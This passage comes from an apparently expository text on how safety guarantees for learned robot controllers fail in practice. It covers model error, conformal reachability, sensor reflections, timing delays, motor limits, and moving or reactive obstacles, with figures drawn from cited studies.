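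A safety margin can cover errors in a model's parameters, but it rarely helps when the model's equation has the wrong form. *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation* (2026) tested two controllers on a simulated wheel, one of them designed to be robust. When only the size of a response was uncertain, the robust controller violated its limits in 0.7% of runs. In another test, the offset of a moving mass determined the wheel's acceleration. Neither design had allowed for this, and both controllers violated their limits in at least 99% of runs.

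### Verified paths from generative planners

If engineers know a bound on the error, they can calculate every state that the robot might reach. Nath, Yin and Chou did this for generative planners in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025). These planners are large neural networks that produce a whole path from inputs such as an image or a written instruction. They often have millions of parameters, but verification tools can handle only a few hundred neurons. Nath and colleagues therefore verified a small network that steers the robot along a path the planner has already produced. In most of their tests, this small network had two hidden layers of eight neurons each.

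The method builds a library of paths:

1. The planner proposes a path, and the program discards it if it hits an obstacle.
2. For each time step, a verification tool computes a box containing every state that the robot could reach from any permitted start under any permitted disturbance.
3. If all the boxes are clear of obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal region, the program stores the path.
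4. During operation, the planner proposes a new path, and the robot follows the most similar one in the library.

Because the robot keeps to one stored path for the whole run, the library needs no shared certificate.

In simulation, a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane followed 78.5% of one planner's 126 paths safely when it executed them directly, and 94.4% when it used the tracking network. The paths in the library were safe from every permitted start. The difference was greater for a wheeled robot given paths by a vision-language model, which completed only 16% of 50 trials safely without the library. However, calculating the boxes is slow, taking 36 minutes for a five-second flight by a quadcopter with 12 state variables.

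Tests would have been a poor substitute for computing the boxes. Nath and colleagues examined one scenario in which a million random simulations produced only seven collisions, but the computed boxes overlapped the obstacle, so the danger was clear at once.

A physical wheeled robot followed paths for two tasks and stayed inside its boxes. The guarantee requires a correct model, disturbances within the assumed bound, a start inside the verified region and known obstacles. It ends with the last time step. If the obstacles have moved since the calculation, the program can compare the stored boxes with the new positions in about 0.12 seconds, provided it is given those positions.

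### Conformal reachability

The model's error often has no known bound. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) estimate one from data using conformal prediction in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. Suppose they record the model's prediction error in each of 1,000 runs that were not used to train it. If the 901st smallest error is 0.2 metres, the error in the next run will be at most 0.2 metres with at least 90% probability, provided that run comes from the same distribution as the others.

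The program then predicts a run from each of N new starting states and checks whether every state within the error bound is safe. If a fraction x̂ of the starting states pass, the probability that a run is safe is at least

(x̂ − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))(1 − α)(1 − δ).

Here α is the permitted failure rate of the error bound, and δ allows for an unrepresentative sample of starting states. Ma and colleagues used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if every starting state passes, the guaranteed probability is only (1 − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. The robot may be much safer than this, but the method cannot prove it with these settings.

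The theorem also assumes that the error bound holds with 90% probability from every starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α removes the need for this assumption. The change lowers the result by less than half a percentage point when every starting state passes.

Ma and colleagues trained policies to earn reward and to pass this check over as many steps as possible, then compared them with five other learning methods in seven simulated settings. When balancing a pole on a cart, their policy kept a high guaranteed probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the others had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Two of the other methods matched it over long horizons on some drone tasks, but only because the drones trained with those methods had learned to stay almost still.

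The guarantee assumes that the robot observes its state perfectly, and it covers only the finished policy. During training the robot explores freely, starting with random actions, so it can crash. A restricted policy class avoids these crashes, but only if an accurate model is available from the start.

### Estimating the error in flight

Conditions can also change after calibration, for example when the wind picks up. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the error while the robot is moving. A small network learns the difference between the model's predictions and the observed motion, and conformal prediction bounds the error that remains. A runtime filter then requires the barrier inequality to hold for the worst error within this bound. As the network improves, the bound shrinks and the robot can pass closer to obstacles.

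A 38-gram quadcopter flew a figure of eight past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. It had to stay at least 1 metre from the centre of each obstacle. The table gives averages over five flights.

| Controller | Time spent too close | Mean distance from the obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound, no learned correction | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Two versions of an earlier adaptive method | 53% | 0.06 m |
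| *Neural Barriers*, learning in flight | 0.38% to 1.43% | 0.16 to 0.18 m |
| *Neural Barriers*, trained beforehand | 0.41% to 1.38% | 0.12 to 0.14 m |

The new controllers were far safer than the earlier adaptive method and less cautious than the worst-case one, but they all broke the limit their certificate was meant to protect. If the barrier function was the same as in the simulations, the drone came about 12 centimetres too close in the worst breach.

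These breaches do not contradict the theory, because the filter used a 90% confidence level and an approximate error bound that relies on noisy estimates of the drone's acceleration. Pan and colleagues also derived a rigorous bound, but it requires known limits on how quickly the error can change, and it is very conservative. In simulations with one obstacle, it increased the mean distance of the controller that learned in flight from 0.16–0.36 metres to 1.1–2.6 metres.

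### Verified controllers that crashed

Sensing errors can invalidate a proof even when the model of the robot's motion is good. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer a small racing car along a hallway using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They tried to prove that the car would drive for seven seconds, through a right-angled turn, without coming within 0.3 metres of a wall. They proved this for 7 of the 12 networks that used 21 LiDAR rays.

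Each network then drove the real car ten times in a hallway of the same dimensions. The table shows how many runs ended without a collision.

| | Reflective surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified networks | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five unverified networks | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the reflective surfaces covered, the verified networks were hardly safer than the others. In the unmodified hallway they crashed in a third of their runs, and one of them crashed every time. The proof assumed that each ray measures the distance to a wall, but when a ray bounces off a shiny surface, there appears to be no wall in that direction. Ivanov and colleagues produced similar crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the turn, but they could not train a network that coped with the missing rays. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution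 Scenarios* (2025) uses the same car to study safety monitoring when rays are missing or noisy.

A mixture of verified policies would have the same weakness if it relied on the same sensor as these networks, which were not mixtures of this kind. Its base policies would all receive the same false distances, and averaging their actions would not correct the error.

If a sensor's error has a known bound, the robot can allow for it by keeping a larger distance from obstacles. The braking vehicle that needed 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second needs 2.2 metres if its true speed is 2.1 metres per second. If its position estimate may also be wrong by 0.1 metres, it has to start braking about 0.3 metres earlier. No reasonable extra distance can allow for a reflected ray, which can hide a wall completely.

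### Distance travelled between updates

The racing car drove at about 2.4 metres per second and updated its steering ten times a second, so it travelled about 0.24 metres between updates. If it was heading towards a side wall at an angle of 20°, it came 0.24 × sin 20° ≈ 0.08 metres closer to the wall between updates. The proof accounted for this regular interval, but not for a missed update. If the car missed one update while heading straight for the wall at the end of the hallway, it would travel 0.48 metres before it could respond, which is more than the verified margin of 0.3 metres.

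A robot that moves at speed v, updates its command every T seconds and receives measurements τ seconds late can travel v(T + τ) before it responds to a change. The designer has to know the largest possible values of T and τ, not just their averages. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) notes that programs sharing a robot's processor can delay one another and cause missed deadlines. The guarantee therefore depends partly on reserving enough computing time for the controller.

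### Motors at their limits

When a policy commands more torque than a motor can deliver, the motor saturates and the robot carries out a weaker action than the one in the proof. *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this on a real robot arm. The learner considered only policies that satisfied a stability condition, much as Perkins and Barto's learner did. The certified policy passed through an intermediate point and completed a handover to a person. A policy learned without the condition moved unstably, and its unsafe behaviour included collisions.

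The researchers then halved the arm's torque limits in software to imitate weaker motors. In at least one movement, the commands reached the new limits without an additional component, called a governor, but stayed below them with it. A stability proof alone would not have shown whether the arm needed the governor.

The verified paths of Nath and colleagues may also require commands outside the motors' range, because their training method penalises such commands but does not rule them out. An engineer should therefore check the range separately.

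### Obstacles that move

A safe set computed for a fixed map does not apply when obstacles move. Suppose a robot needs 1 second and 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second, and a person walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second. They must be at least 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 metres apart when the robot starts braking for it to stop in time. The person may then keep walking and run into the stopped robot. The states in which a robot stands still are invariant only if nothing can run into it, which means that many proofs based on a safe stopping position no longer hold. A designer can restore a guarantee by assuming a maximum speed for every obstacle, but the robot then has to leave much more room.

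In their August 2026 survey, Shen and colleagues write that success and collision rates are not enough to show whether a learned planner will stay safe in rare situations. People may stop suddenly, turn, give way, ignore the robot or walk in groups, and simulators reproduce such behaviour poorly. The robot's movement also affects which people it can see, so a planner may have to choose a longer route to see round a corner.

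Some planners in the survey switch between policies according to the level of danger. One uses a simple controller in open space, a learned policy near obstacles and a conservative policy in emergencies, with fixed distance thresholds. Shen and colleagues warn that such hand-written rules may not suit other surroundings and that frequent switching can make a robot oscillate. They recommend combining learned policies with formal methods such as barrier functions, reachability analysis and conformal prediction.

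Such a combination can still leave many collisions. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) added a filter to a policy that turns images and instructions into robot actions. The filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%.

### People who react to the robot

People also change their behaviour in response to the robot. Pedestrians may cross in front of a slow car but wait for a fast one, so data from the slow car cannot calibrate a guarantee for the fast one. Whenever a robot learns a new policy, people may react differently. Data on how people react to two base policies also does not show how they will react to a blend of the two.

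Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, limit how much the policy can change at once. The car keeps a certain distance r from each pedestrian's predicted path, in addition to the usual safety distance. After many runs with one policy, the program calculates the distance q that would have been enough for it. A smaller distance would change the car's route and so might change the pedestrians' behaviour. If κ is an upper limit on how strongly they respond to a change in r, and q is no larger than r, the next distance is

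r_new = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

With r = 2 metres, q = 0.5 metres and κ = 0.5, the new distance is (0.5 + 1)/1.5 = 1 metre. The car is now keeping 1 metre less distance, so the pedestrians may deviate by up to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 metres more than before, and q plus this allowance is 1 metre. Switching to 0.5 metres at once would leave no allowance for their reaction.

In a simulation with one pedestrian, the distance settled at about 0.78 metres, and the pedestrian stayed within it in at least the intended 90% of runs. When the program used q directly, this share fell almost to zero in the early rounds. In a second simulation, where a drone flew among five others, the distance fell from 8 metres to about 1. No method had a collision, probably because the other drones had themselves learned to avoid collisions. The distance converged, but the theory did not guarantee this, because the proof requires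 κ to be below 1/3 and this simulation used 0.6.

The guarantee depends on a starting distance that is already safe and on knowing how strongly people can respond to a change in the car's behaviour. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that a small change in the car's behaviour causes only a proportionately small change in a pedestrian's. But a real pedestrian may decide to cross because the car is slightly slower, and so take a completely different path.

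### Harm outside the safe set

A robot can satisfy its certificate and still cause damage that the safe set does not exclude. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes an arm that stacked blocks under a safety filter. The filter did not enforce collision avoidance, so the arm became increasingly likely to knock into the blocks once two or three were in place. More often, the arm failed because the filter moved the gripper into a position from which it could no longer grasp the next block.

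Similarly, the quadcopter certificate does not include obstacles. More accurate sensors or a better model would not fix this, because the designer has to identify each kind of harm, express it in terms of the state and include it in the safe set before proving anything about the policies.
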